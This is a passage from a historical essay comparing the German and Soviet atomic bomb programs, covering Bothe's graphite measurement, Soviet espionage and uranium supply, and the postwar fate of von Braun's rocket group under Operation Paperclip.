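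It was a good estimate. The Americans needed three years and nine months from Roosevelt's meeting with Bush to the first test, with hundreds of times more money. Three years from the meeting with Speer would have been June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered. The British MAUD committee had promised a bomb by the end of 1943, about a year and a half too early, but its forecast helped start the program that succeeded. The more accurate estimate given to Speer helped persuade him not to start a bomb program.

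The two governments also had different expectations of the war. In a review of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) notes that the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 were pivotal on both sides. The Germans concluded that a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war, while the Allies thought it could be decisive if the war went on long enough.

In Ermenc's *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, recorded in 1967, Heisenberg confirmed that the physicists had asked for so little money that Speer thought the work could not be important. He said they had kept the request small on purpose. Heisenberg did nothing to change Speer's mind, whereas Groves had hidden his own doubts from DuPont.

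### Bothe's graphite measurement

Fermi slowed the neutrons in his reactor with graphite, which industry could make by the tonne. The Germans used heavy water, and popular histories often blame this choice on one experiment by the Heidelberg physicist Walther Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the German reports and recalculated the result.

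In January 1941 Bothe and Jensen built a sphere of Siemens graphite, probably the purest carbon then made in large quantities. The sphere was 110 cm across. They put a neutron source in the middle and measured how the number of neutrons changed with distance. From this they calculated the diffusion length, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before an atom absorbs them. It was 36 cm, while Heisenberg's theory had implied 61 cm.

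Impurities could have explained the difference, so they burned a sample and tested the ash. If the ash had contained everything responsible for the extra absorption, it should have stopped about 25 percent of the neutrons reaching it, but it stopped only about 7 percent. Bothe concluded that carbon itself absorbed too many neutrons and that graphite would hardly work without enriched uranium.

Bothe was wrong about carbon for two reasons. His value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons was about a fifth too low, which made his absorption figure for the graphite about a fifth too high. Fermi used the same faulty value. The larger problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. About seven boron atoms per million in Bothe's graphite were enough to more than double its absorption. Much of the boron had escaped as vapour when the sample burned.

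Within three months, in April 1941, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported that the Siemens graphite contained boron, which might account for Bothe's result, and that some of the boron could have evaporated in the burning. The army's review of February 1942 mentioned the boron and acknowledged that pure carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had found. The review still rejected graphite, on the grounds that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Georg Joos, a colleague of Hanle's, had already tried and failed to remove boron from graphite by heating it. The only carbon he found that was pure enough came from sugar and starch.

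Supply was another obstacle. Siemens made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, until imports stopped in January 1940. It then turned increasingly to coke made from coal, which German steelworks also needed badly. Park and colleagues conclude that a reactor built from Siemens graphite would have had to be impractically large.

The Americans came close to giving up on graphite too. In the same month as Bothe, Fermi burned some and found less absorption in the ash than he expected. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping. He raised this with National Carbon, the largest graphite firm, which had tested the material for him, but a physicist there thought the idea was not worth investigating. The breakthrough came in 1942, when project scientists found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. The project also had a wartime priority so high that the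 government took over National Carbon's production capacity within a week. Szilard and Hanle had both guessed right about the boron, but Hanle had no access to such pure coke and no such priority.

Not everyone has accepted that purer German graphite was out of reach. After the war a former Siemens manager wrote to Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied it for scientific purposes at any time, if asked. Park and colleagues think he meant a small quantity, purified by a heat treatment that removes most other impurities but not boron. Popp and colleagues overstate the opposite case by calling Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct". The graphite study they cite found it about 20 percent too high. They also date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, eight months before the experiment that they say led to it.

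Heisenberg continued to blame Bothe. In the 1967 interview he suggested that air between the blocks had absorbed neutrons, but according to the recalculation, even 1 percent of air would have produced a far higher reading than Bothe's. He also gave a better explanation: "There were so few groups that we never did an experiment twice." A program that small has little protection against an expert's mistake, although Hanle did catch this one. Even if Bothe had measured carbon correctly, the army would still have had only impure graphite, so his error probably delayed the program little, if at all.

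### Heavy water and the last reactor

The choice of heavy water left Germany dependent on a single plant, at Vemork in occupied Norway. Popp and colleagues put its early output at about 10 kg a month, which later improvements raised to 180 kg. The army's 1942 review described ways of making much more in Germany, but Germany never built a large plant of its own. The United States spent $27 million, several times the German project's entire budget, on heavy water plants that were only a backup.

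Norwegian commandos blew up the Vemork equipment in February 1943 and destroyed more than 500 kg of heavy water, according to MiGFlug. Even at its best rate, the plant needed about three months to replace the loss. A year after the raid, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock towards Germany, killing 18 people, 14 of them Norwegian civilians. But Speer had turned down a bomb program eight months before the first attack, so the sabotage delayed a reactor rather than a bomb.

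Heisenberg's group made its last attempt at a working reactor in early 1945, in a cave at Haigerloch, a small town in south-western Germany where it had moved to escape the bombing of Berlin. The physicists hung cubes of uranium metal in about 1,400 kg of heavy water. The pile multiplied neutrons but could not sustain a chain reaction, because each generation of neutrons was only 85 percent as large as the one before, by MiGFlug's figure. The 500 kg of heavy water lost at Vemork would have increased Heisenberg's supply by more than a third, so the sabotage may have kept Germany from succeeding. Competition within the program did not help either. According to the Max Planck Society, Diebner's own group at Gottow, near Berlin, ran separate reactor experiments.

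Even a working reactor at Haigerloch would not have brought Germany close to a bomb. The first American heavy water reactor, which started in May 1944, used about 6,300 kg of heavy water and ran at 300 kilowatts. At that power it would have needed decades to make enough plutonium for one weapon. Germany was also short of uranium. It produced about 13,700 kg of the metal during the whole war, roughly a seventh of what the Americans loaded into their pilot reactor at Oak Ridge.

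### What Heisenberg knew and wanted

In the summer of 1945 the British held Heisenberg, Hahn, Diebner and seven other German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded them with hidden microphones. Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), describes their reaction to the news of Hiroshima on 6 August. Heisenberg first attributed the report to "some dilettante in America". He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, but Hahn objected that Heisenberg had once told him a bomb would need very little. Just over a week later Heisenberg gave his colleagues a better but still inaccurate calculation.

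The scientists then discussed why they had not built a bomb themselves. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. His colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker gave a more flattering reason, that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn did not believe him. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, told Diebner it was absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for everyone.

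Historians have argued over these conversations since the British released the transcripts in 1992. The journalist Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argued that Heisenberg understood the bomb well enough and deliberately steered the authorities away from it. The small request to Speer fits this, as does Heisenberg's refusal to let the army take from occupied Copenhagen a particle accelerator that could have made the first traces of plutonium. But he had other reasons to leave the accelerator where it was. It belonged to the institute of his old friend Bohr, and Landsman (2002) describes him trying to protect that institute and others from looting. Heisenberg also warned in 1967 against idealising the request to Speer, saying the physicists had also feared for their own safety if thousands of people worked on a bomb and nothing came of it.

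Paul Lawrence Rose took nearly the opposite view in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998). He argued that Heisenberg had wrongly believed a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, and that the moral scruples were invented later to cover the mistake. Heisenberg's first reaction at Farm Hall supports this, but Hahn's objection counts against it. Heisenberg and Cassidy's *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (1995) also counts against it, because it presents a February 1942 talk where Heisenberg correctly explained how to obtain material for a bomb. However, he could have explained this without knowing how much material a bomb requires.

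Walker attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. He thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, while the state never made the industrial effort. Popp and colleagues agree about the state but not about the scientists. They found no German work on the theory of a bomb beyond half a page in one of Heisenberg's reactor reports, yet physicists in Germany still had time to publish some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. They conclude that Germany never started a bomb program, and so did not fail at one.

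Popp's explanation of the ignorance seems the most convincing. Heisenberg gave a poor answer in 1945 because he had never needed to work out a good one. It is harder to establish why he never did, since the surviving reports cannot show what people chose not to investigate. The physicists had a motive for keeping the project modest that involved neither sabotage nor incompetence. Landsman notes that Heisenberg saved a number of his students and collaborators from almost certain death at the front by recruiting them. A small reactor project could keep protecting people this way for years, whereas a failed bomb project could have endangered everyone in it.

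### Would better physics have produced an industry?

Wellerstein argues that Germany's failure to reach the stage of industrial production matters much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. For the period after June 1942 he is clearly right. Even if Heisenberg had done a perfect calculation that summer, Germany would still have lacked enriched uranium, clean graphite and tonnes of heavy water, and it had less than three years before its defeat. Reed criticises Walker for treating German and Allied understanding in 1942 as equal, but still calls the debate over Heisenberg's grasp of bomb physics "largely pointless" because a German bomb was impossible anyway.

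The claim is weaker for 1940, because industry and understanding were not separate then. Frisch and Peierls took only a few days to write the memorandum that started the British effort. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent, and Popp and colleagues consider this the greatest obstacle to a German program, because without one officials had no sound basis for committing large sums. Reed, one of the paper's three authors, is less categorical here than in his review. The three rule out a uranium bomb but allow that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started a determined program by about mid-1940. Money alone would not have prevented this, since the American plutonium plant cost about half as much as Germany spent on the V-2 rocket.

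They still consider success very unlikely, because their schedule assumes no major delays and Germany would have had to build its plants underground to protect them from bombing. A German memorandum might also have had no effect. By mid-1940 Germany had defeated France, and its leaders saw no need for a new weapon. Officials could ignore such findings, as Briggs did with the British ones in Washington.

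## The Soviet atomic bomb: espionage, a few physicists and a mobilised state

### A slow start in wartime

The Soviet Union had a strong school of nuclear physics before the war, centred on Leningrad. In 1939 and 1940 two young physicists there, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, published calculations of the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. In an unpublished 1941 paper they found, much as Frisch and Peierls had, that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tonnes. The two results were less independent than they look. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, points out that both pairs had worked from the same article by Peierls.

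The German invasion of June 1941 stopped this work. Igor Kurchatov, who had led nuclear research at Leningrad's main physics institute, went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines. His former student Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the research had become secret, and in mid-1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, an account based on Russian publications, Shamberg (2001) doubts that the letter was decisive, because Stalin's government already had many intelligence reports that supported the same conclusion.

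One of those reports came from a member of the Cambridge spy ring in Britain, who told Moscow about the MAUD committee's findings in autumn 1941. Holloway identifies the spy as John Cairncross, while Shamberg says it was Donald Maclean. Nobody acted on the report, because Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap and the German army was approaching Moscow. Stalin did not order the Academy of Sciences to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible until 28 September 1942.

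Stalin reportedly wanted Abram Ioffe, the 63-year-old head of the Leningrad institute, to direct the work. Ioffe declined and recommended Kurchatov, who was 40 and not yet a member of the Academy. Kurchatov first read the MAUD report in late 1942 and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In March 1943 he wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister who oversaw the project day to day, that a reactor might produce plutonium for a bomb. That soon became his main goal. He also told Pervukhin that espionage let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the research, as quoted in a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) profile of Holloway. By July he had gone through 237 reports from the United States, including 29 on graphite reactors.

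He had few people to use them. His new Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow employed 74 people in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, an institutional history by Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), puts the staff at 100 for that year. In September 1944 Kurchatov pleaded with Beria for more support. Even in May 1945, according to Holloway, the two men asked Stalin for only about 400 more people. For two and a half years the Soviet Union had capable physicists and a large collection of American research reports, but almost no uranium.

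### Beria's committee and Kurchatov's colleagues

This period ended two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, which prompted Stalin to set up a Special Committee on 20 August 1945. Beria chaired the committee, which had power over every ministry. Two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. Boris Vannikov, the wartime munitions minister, headed the new directorate that built and ran the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

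Beria's effect on the schedule is as hard to isolate as Groves's. He replaced the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, whose management Kurchatov had found unsatisfactory. Khariton considered Beria the embodiment of evil but also called him a first-class manager. But almost as soon as Beria took over, he received unlimited resources, which Molotov had never had.

In November 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin about the new management, saying that Beria waved the conductor's baton without understanding the score, and asked to leave. He left the committee in December and lost his institute in August 1946. The work went on without him, though he was the best-known physicist involved. His departure is the closest the program came to a test of how much it depended on particular individuals, but the test is weak because he had not been leading any of the program's main parts.

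Five other physicists did lead them:

| Physicist | What he led |
|---|---|
| Igor Kurchatov | The whole scientific program, and the graphite reactors that made plutonium |
| Yulii Khariton | Bomb design, at a secret laboratory in the town of Sarov |
| Yakov Zeldovich | The theory of the explosion |
| Isaak Kikoin | Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through very fine filters |
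| Abram Alikhanov | Heavy water reactors, at his own Laboratory No. 3 |

Only the first three led work that went into the 1949 bomb. Alikhanov's reactors were expected to need 10 to 15 times less uranium than other types, which would have been valuable in 1946, but the first experimental one was not ready until April 1949. Kikoin's plant in the Urals broke down repeatedly. Beria visited, gave the engineers three months to fix it, and warned them to "prepare rusks", meaning to pack for prison. They improved the plant, but it still could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb. A second plant, which used a giant electromagnet, had to finish the enrichment, and the material went into a bomb only in 1951. Losing Kikoin or Alikhanov would probably not have delayed the first test, though their projects were backups in case plutonium failed.

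### What the spies supplied

Klaus Fuchs was the most important source. A German communist who had fled to Britain, he joined the British bomb research in 1941, volunteered his help to the Soviet embassy, and refused payment. At Los Alamos he worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb. His detailed description of the bomb reached Soviet scientists in the second half of 1945.

Theodore Hall, a physicist who was still a teenager when he began spying, gave Moscow a second account of the implosion work, which helped it compare sources. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on rough sketches of parts and was much less useful. Oscar Seborer, an engineer and the fourth known spy at Los Alamos, remained hidden for 70 years. He passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*.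 Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes, who identified him, were still waiting for government files that might show exactly what he knew.

Kurchatov received all of this intelligence and, with special permission, showed parts of it only to Khariton and a handful of others. He feared at first that the documents had been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists, so his laboratories repeated experiments and calculations before relying on the material. Khariton gave the designers general instructions, and they had to justify each choice with their own work. Most of them did not know they were copying an American bomb, and many learned this only in the 1990s.

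This arrangement let the leaders check their scientists' results against the intelligence. If a Soviet team reached the American result independently, both the team's work and the document were probably sound. The arrangement also reduced the effort the intelligence saved, because the scientists still had to do much of the work themselves.

Beria also used American experience to check his scientists. Moments after the first Soviet test, he telephoned a physicist who had watched an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946 and asked whether this explosion looked the same and whether Kurchatov was bluffing.

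### Why the first bomb was a copy

In 1992 Khariton publicly confirmed that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. He rejected claims by some former intelligence officers that spies were its real creators, but he defended the decision to copy. The United States had already shown that its design worked, and he thought using any other would have been irresponsible while only the Americans had the bomb.

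The scientists also had personal reasons for caution. Stalin and Beria did not fully trust them and wanted the American design. Veterans of the project told Khariton that Beria kept a list of the people involved, grouped by importance. Those at the top would receive the highest civilian honour if the test succeeded and be shot if it failed. The story is hearsay, but a scientist who believed it would have been unlikely to propose an untried design.

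Soviet designers already had an idea for a better bomb. They began experiments on it in spring 1948, and in 1949 Zeldovich and three colleagues reported that it was clearly superior. The version tested in September 1951 was lighter and more powerful than the copy of the American bomb. Khariton later wrote that the decision to use the American design had slowed this work, so the espionage probably delayed the second Soviet bomb, although it brought forward the first.

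### Where the uranium came from

At the end of the war the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Holloway sees this as the main difference from the Manhattan Project, which could draw on rich ore from the Belgian Congo. The known Soviet deposits were in Central Asia, where 565 people worked in the mines in April 1945. Donkeys and the occasional camel carried the ore down from the Pamir mountains. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote a veteran who thought Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942 without the war, but they would probably have lacked the uranium to do so.

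Kurchatov needed about 50 tonnes of pure uranium for an experimental reactor. In December 1944 a Moscow institute delivered the first ingot, which weighed a little over a kilogram.

The Soviet project also obtained uranium from Germany. In May 1945 Khariton and Kikoin went there with a search party and found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tonnes from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone. The compounds the Soviet party found went to a factory near Moscow, where captured German specialists helped turn them into metal. On 25 December 1946 Kurchatov started the first reactor in the Soviet Union, with 45 tonnes of uranium and about 400 tonnes of graphite. Fermi's reactor had needed similar amounts four years earlier.

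According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed the German find had saved a year on this reactor. The mining figures in Shamberg make that plausible:

| Year | From Soviet Central Asia (tonnes of uranium) | From Eastern Europe (tonnes of uranium) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | No figure | 60 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

The 60 tonnes of uranium from Eastern Europe arrived gradually during 1946, and the factory would have needed months to refine it. Without the German stock, the reactor would probably not have started until well into 1947. By then the shortage was easing, because prospectors had found large deposits in the mountains on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

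### Plants, prisoners and 600,000 workers

Kurchatov had his engineers begin designing a full-size plutonium reactor in March 1946, nine months before the small one ran. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built it and the chemical plants beside it at a closed site in the southern Urals. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on Kikoin's enrichment plant, where most of the construction machinery arrived only in 1948 and 1949. A prisoner who far exceeded his quota there could count the day as three days of his sentence. Wellerstein suspects that fewer Soviet workers than American ones were free to quit.

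The plutonium reactor reached full power in June 1948, but repeated breakdowns forced a shutdown from January to late March 1949. The chemical plant delivered its first plutonium solution in February, and metalworkers finished the bomb's plutonium parts in early August. The test took place in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
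| First full-size plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3 years 9 months |
| First plutonium from the main plant | February 1945 | February 1949 | 4 years |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

The Soviet program was four years behind the American one both when it started its first reactor and when it tested its first bomb. Each country took about 32 months to get from the reactor to the test, although Kurchatov had a description of the finished American bomb throughout that period.

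Fissile material was the bottleneck. Until late 1946 the program was short of uranium. After that it had to wait for builders to complete the reactor and the chemical plant, and then for engineers to make them work.

Official figures from 1951, which Holloway cites, show more than 600,000 people involved in the program. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and production plants. About half the workforce was prospecting for uranium or mining it, whereas the Manhattan Project spent about 5 percent of its money on special materials.

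The total is a poor guide to how many people the first bomb required. It dates from two years after the test, when the program was building more reactors and mining far more ore. It is also unclear whether it counts everyone ever hired or only those employed at one time. Wellerstein compares an estimate of 600,000 with the roughly 610,000 people the Manhattan Project hired in total, which makes the two efforts look about equal. But Holloway's breakdown appears to be a count of people employed at one time. If so, it should be compared with the American peak of 125,310, which would make the Soviet program nearly five times larger.

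### How much time did espionage save?

Estimates range from a few months to a few years, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | What saved the time | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications cited by Shamberg | The American bomb design | One year | Not stated |
| Holloway, in the Carnegie Corporation of New York profile | Stolen secrets in general | "Months or even years" | A historian's judgement; the profile also quotes Kurchatov's letter |
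| Atomic Heritage Foundation summary | Spying in general | Six months to two years | "Scholarship", with no calculation |

People most often repeat the last estimate, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). In his 2018 interview, Holloway gave no number, saying only that Soviet physicists could have managed without the intelligence, though more slowly.

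None of these figures comes from a schedule, but the dates allow a rough estimate. Khariton's team had solved the design problems by January 1949, seven months before the plutonium parts were ready, and spent those months on tests. If the tests needed all seven months, every extra month of design work would have delayed the bomb by a month. If the team could have done them faster, the design could have been finished up to seven months later without delaying the bomb. Assuming the design would have taken another year without Fuchs, the first nuclear test would have come five to twelve months later, in 1950.

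The timing of the improved Soviet design also suggests that copying the American one saved at most about two years. The improved design was ready for testing 25 months after the copy, even though work on the copy had taken people away from it. A team working only on the improved design should have finished sooner, unless it needed the experience of building the first bomb.

Intelligence about production could in principle have been more useful, because production determined how quickly the project could advance. Bothe's measurement had led the Germans to reject graphite, whereas Kurchatov knew by 1943 that the Americans were pursuing graphite reactors and plutonium. But he could not build a reactor until German uranium reached him at the end of 1945. By then the United States had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that described its main methods, and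 Soviet specialists had translated it. They chose gaseous diffusion largely because of it. They had not learned how to manufacture the filters from either the report or the spies, so nine Soviet institutions competed to develop one.

A total saving from espionage of up to about a year fits these dates better than two years. If so, all the spies together saved roughly as much time as the uranium that Khariton and Kikoin found in Germany.

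The estimate could be too low. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, thinks espionage helped the Soviet scientists much more than they were willing to admit, and they had reasons to play it down. Stalin and Beria might also have interfered more if the scientists had pursued an unproven Soviet design. Evidence is still emerging, and in October 2025 Russia's foreign intelligence service declassified more papers, including a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov on enrichment methods, according to TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025).

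### What the Americans expected

American officials and scientists spent four years guessing when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The historian Gordin collected their forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and most of the predicted dates were too late.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | December 1945 | Perhaps late 1947 |
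| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if done in complete secrecy |
| Actual test | | August 1949 |

Further study did not improve predictions of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. According to a history published by the CIA, the agency's projections became "more precise but less accurate" between 1946 and the test, as analysts moved from a range of 1950–53 towards the later year. Gordin also notes that people predicted a bomb in "five years" in 1945, and were still predicting "five years" in 1947 and 1949.

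People with more access to secrets tended to predict a later Soviet bomb, and Groves had the most access. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years in all at a peacetime pace. He knew how much construction a bomb required, and he knew the closely guarded secret that an American and British trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

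Groves was right that ore and industry would slow the program, as Gordin acknowledges, but he wrongly treated both as nearly fixed. Known uranium was scarce mainly because hardly anyone had needed to look for it, and Soviet prospectors found plenty once they searched. Groves judged Soviet industry by what a ruined economy could normally support, but Stalin was prepared to deprive civilians and to use prison labour and equipment seized from Eastern Europe. Groves also seems to have left Soviet spying out of his estimate, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

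Gordin thinks the physicists came closer because physics was the one part of the work that state terror could not speed up. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his own finding that uranium and industry caused most of the delay. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz may have assumed that a determined government could build the plants in a little more time than the Americans needed. The Soviet program took four years from the creation of Beria's committee, three months longer than the American program took from Roosevelt's meeting with Bush.

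## Operation Paperclip and Wernher von Braun's rocket group

### The V-2

Nazi Germany built an industry for the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, but never built one for the atomic bomb. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in flight and then coasts to its target. According to Enscore's *Operation Paperclip at Fort Bliss* (1998), the V-2 was 14 metres long, weighed about 13 tonnes at launch and could carry a one-ton warhead roughly 300 km.

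The V-2's engine produced 25 tonnes of thrust, about 85 times as much as the German army's first design of the early 1930s. A turbine drove the pumps that fed it liquid oxygen and alcohol, and onboard instruments kept the missile on course. The Allies had nothing comparable. The WAC Corporal, an American liquid-fuelled rocket that first flew in autumn 1945, produced about 0.7 tonnes.

The Germans were ahead mainly because their army had started early and paid for a large organisation. The American inventor Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and Enscore notes that he had already found many of the solutions the Germans reached. But Goddard was a loner who rarely published. The German army hired Wernher von Braun in 1932, when he was a 20-year-old student, and in 1937 moved his group to a new test centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The centre came to employ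 thousands of people, and the V-2 made its first successful flight in October 1942.

Few programs have had to define their core group as exactly as the German rocket program did. In April 1945, von Braun and General Walter Dornberger, the program's military head, received orders to pick its 450 most important people and take them to Bavaria.

The V-2 failed as a weapon. The historian Michael Neufeld, von Braun's biographer, says in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019) that it killed about 5,000 people and that Germany would have done better to invest in aircraft.

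### Forced labour at Mittelbau-Dora

After British bombers attacked Peenemünde in August 1943, Germany moved V-2 assembly into tunnels near Nordhausen. The rocket program's leaders and Speer's armaments ministry had already decided to use concentration camp prisoners as workers. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, the first 107 arrived on 28 August, and by the end of January 1944 the camp, called Dora, held 12,682. Most slept in the tunnels, with little water and few toilets, while blasting went on beside them. Registered deaths rose from 5 in September to 669 in January. From September 1944 the factory produced 600 to 700 missiles a month.

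Dora became the centre of a larger camp system, Mittelbau, where most prisoners worked on construction. About 60,000 people passed through the system, and the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial gives 20,000 deaths as a conservative minimum. The memorial's register lists 11,089 names, but *The Numbers of the Dead*, its note on the register, explains that many victims are missing, including an estimated 10,000 who died during the evacuations of April and May 1945. Neufeld puts the total at up to 25,000. He attributes at least 10,000 of the deaths to the V-2 program, twice the number killed by the missile itself. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex* says tens of thousands died to build the V-2, but it appears to count deaths across the whole camp system.

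Some of the men involved later held senior posts in the American space program. Arthur Rudolph, who had managed production at the tunnel factory, ran the office in charge of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. He left the United States in 1984 rather than fight a Justice Department case over his wartime role.

### Who and what Paperclip brought over

Operation Paperclip was the American program to recruit German and Austrian specialists, partly for their knowledge and partly to keep them away from the Soviet Union. Totals vary with the period and the definition. Enscore counts 642 people up to the end of 1952, and Neufeld at least 1,000 by the 1960s. The National Archives holds files on more than 1,500, but these also cover similar programs.

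Von Braun's group made up at most a fifth of the Paperclip specialists. By February 1946, 118 of its members had reached Fort Bliss, an Army post in Texas, and later arrivals brought the number to about 127. The Air Force recruited more Paperclip specialists than any other service, as Neufeld points out in The Space Review's *Operation Paperclip*, but they received much less publicity than von Braun's group.

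The Army also shipped home 300 freight-car loads of V-2 parts, enough for about 100 rockets, and 14 tons of Peenemünde documents that the Germans had hidden in a mine. This weakens the transfer test, because the people, hardware and papers all arrived within about a year. American engineers who never worked with von Braun could also learn from the hardware and papers.

### Five years at Fort Bliss

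About 30 of the Germans went to the White Sands test range in New Mexico to help assemble and fire the captured V-2s. General Electric was in charge of preparing the rockets, and it needed the Germans less as its own staff gained experience, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Launch of a V-2 Rocket From America* (2021). The group's main job was to develop Hermes II, an experimental cruise missile that would take off on top of a V-2, but it never became a weapon.

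Money for missile research was scarce after the war, and the group often had to set up its own laboratories in old barracks. At first the Army also denied the group technical journals and contact with American experts, so its members lectured one another on their specialties.

Enscore nevertheless calls the period one of "unprecedented achievement", which fairly describes the launches at White Sands. They continued until 1952 and produced the first photographs of Earth from space, but the rockets used a design that had already flown in 1942. In its five years at Fort Bliss, the group brought no new missile into service.

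Many members of the group had built the V-2 under von Braun when the German army gave them what they needed. In Texas they still had their knowledge but no well-funded program, and they did not lead the field. The comparison is imperfect, because they had also lost most of their colleagues, suppliers and test stands. But American designers had much the same experience. Karel Bossart, a Belgian-born engineer at the aircraft maker Convair, began work on a long-range missile for the Air Force in 1946. The Air Force cancelled it the next year to save money, and Bossart could fly only three test rockets with the remaining money.

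### The Redstone and Explorer 1

In 1950 the Army moved its rocket work to Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama. The Korean War began that summer, and military budgets rose. The group now had a missile to build, the Redstone, a heavier successor to the V-2 with an American engine. It first flew in August 1953.

Von Braun's group would have been hard to replace on the Redstone missile. When the group asked industry for bids to make it, no company responded, according to *The Center in the Saturn Years* (Dunar and Waring, 1999), a chapter of a NASA history. The Defense Department had to persuade the car maker Chrysler to take the job. The Huntsville laboratories designed and built the first 17 missiles themselves and trained Chrysler's staff before handing over the work.

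In September 1956 the group launched a modified Redstone with extra stages to a height of about 1,100 km. The final stage was a dummy. With a live one, the rocket could probably have put a small satellite into orbit a year before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. But the government had given the satellite project to a Navy team, Vanguard, and told the Army not to compete.

In November 1957, after Sputnik, Washington reversed its decision and allowed the group to launch a satellite. The group launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, 84 days later, on 31 January 1958. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built the satellite and the rocket's upper stages. The physicist James Van Allen, who had flown instruments on the White Sands V-2s, supplied the main experiment.

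Vanguard reached orbit on 17 March, so by the duplication test von Braun's group gained the United States about six weeks. The group might have gained up to 18 months if the government had let it try for orbit in 1956.

### American rockets that did not depend on the group

JPL grew out of a rocket project that began at the California Institute of Technology in 1936. In the first half of April 1945, while von Braun's group was still in Germany, the Caltech team launched 17 of its own small missiles at Fort Bliss. Several of its members had already founded Aerojet, which later made engines for the Air Force's Titan missiles and the main engine of the Apollo spacecraft.

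Bossart designed the first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas. The Air Force revived his project in 1951 and gave it top priority in 1954, once hydrogen bombs had become light enough for a missile to carry. General Bernard Schriever ran the program. To save weight, Bossart used steel tanks so thin that they crumpled unless pressurized. The Atlas flew its full range in November 1958, and in 1962 it carried John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth.

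The Navy at first planned to put the Jupiter, a medium-range missile from Huntsville, on its ships. It withdrew in 1956 because it wanted solid fuel, which is safer to keep on a submarine. Lockheed built the Polaris instead, with motors from Aerojet, and the first submarine armed with it went on patrol in November 1960.

The Jupiter also had an Air Force rival, the Thor, which Douglas Aircraft built for the same range. Huntsville's Jupiter made its first successful long flight in May 1957, about four months before the Thor's in September.

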